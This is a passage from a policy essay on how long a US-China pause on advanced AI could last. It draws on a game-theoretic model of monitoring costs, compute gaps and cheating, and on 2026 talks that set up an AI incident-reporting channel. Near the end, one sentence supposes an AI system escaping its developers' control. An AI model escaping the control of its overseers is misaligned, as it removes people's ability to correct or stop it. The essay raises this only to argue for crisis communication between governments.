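China's own research capacity matters much more than the interval. Gan's main case gives the follower very little research capacity of its own. Alexander estimates that China has a tenth of the leader's computing power. If the follower has that much and copies correspondingly less, Gan's other cases suggest that support would end between month 2.5 and month 8. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, there would be no agreement at this monitoring cost.

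How long a pause can last also depends on how fast chips accumulate. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, support for the pause would end in month 10.9. If neither country could add chips during the pause, the time to respond to cheating wouldn't shrink in this model, though in practice safety research might still produce better software that a cheating country could use. Plan A's second pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as Gan's main case would support, so its limits on chips are essential.

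Research transparency could make the pause harder to maintain. Sharing algorithms would bring the two countries closer in capability, so one that cheated could get ahead at once. Gan finds that if the countries are equal and even a tiny lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring is enough. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, support for the pause lasts until month 12.4. But transparency might also make secret research easier to notice and lower the cost of inspections, which his comparison holds fixed.

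Halving the cost of monitoring extends support to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If the other country needs two months to restart its research after a discovery, support ends in month 10.9. If both countries promise to do equally effective safety research, and inspectors also check this, the promise extends support to month 25.5 because a safer pause is worth more to each country.

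Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring himself, so 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast, of how long a treaty would last. If governments believed the dangers were as high as in his simulations, they would support a pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so deadly that a country would rather wait than restart in response to cheating, and its rival would know this. After six months of safety research, a race would be less dangerous, so the threat to restart would become believable.

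The date also depends on Gan's decision to count being overtaken as a defeat. If only arriving first mattered, the follower would have less reason to cheat, and the agreement could last longer.

Governments might also demand more certainty than the game requires. If inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of discovering a cheat in time, the cheat has a 68 per cent chance of success. Reducing this to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, at a cost of about 5.2. The pause is worth only 1.5 in the model, so the cost of monitoring would have to fall by at least 70 per cent before either country agreed to pay for it.

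### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have started to talk about AI, although both publicly oppose a slowdown. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. At the end of November, Amodei praised the White House for setting up the reporting channel and encouraging further cooperation.

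A hotline could help if an AI system escaped its developers' control, because one government could warn the other before anyone mistook the accident for an attack. But it wouldn't let either government count the other's chips or check what its companies are training. Rights to do that would take longer to negotiate, and the AI Futures Project expects that even agreeing on auditors would be harder for the two countries than for Washington alone. If only nine months separate human-level AI from superhuman AI, the two governments would have to settle most of the details before that period began.
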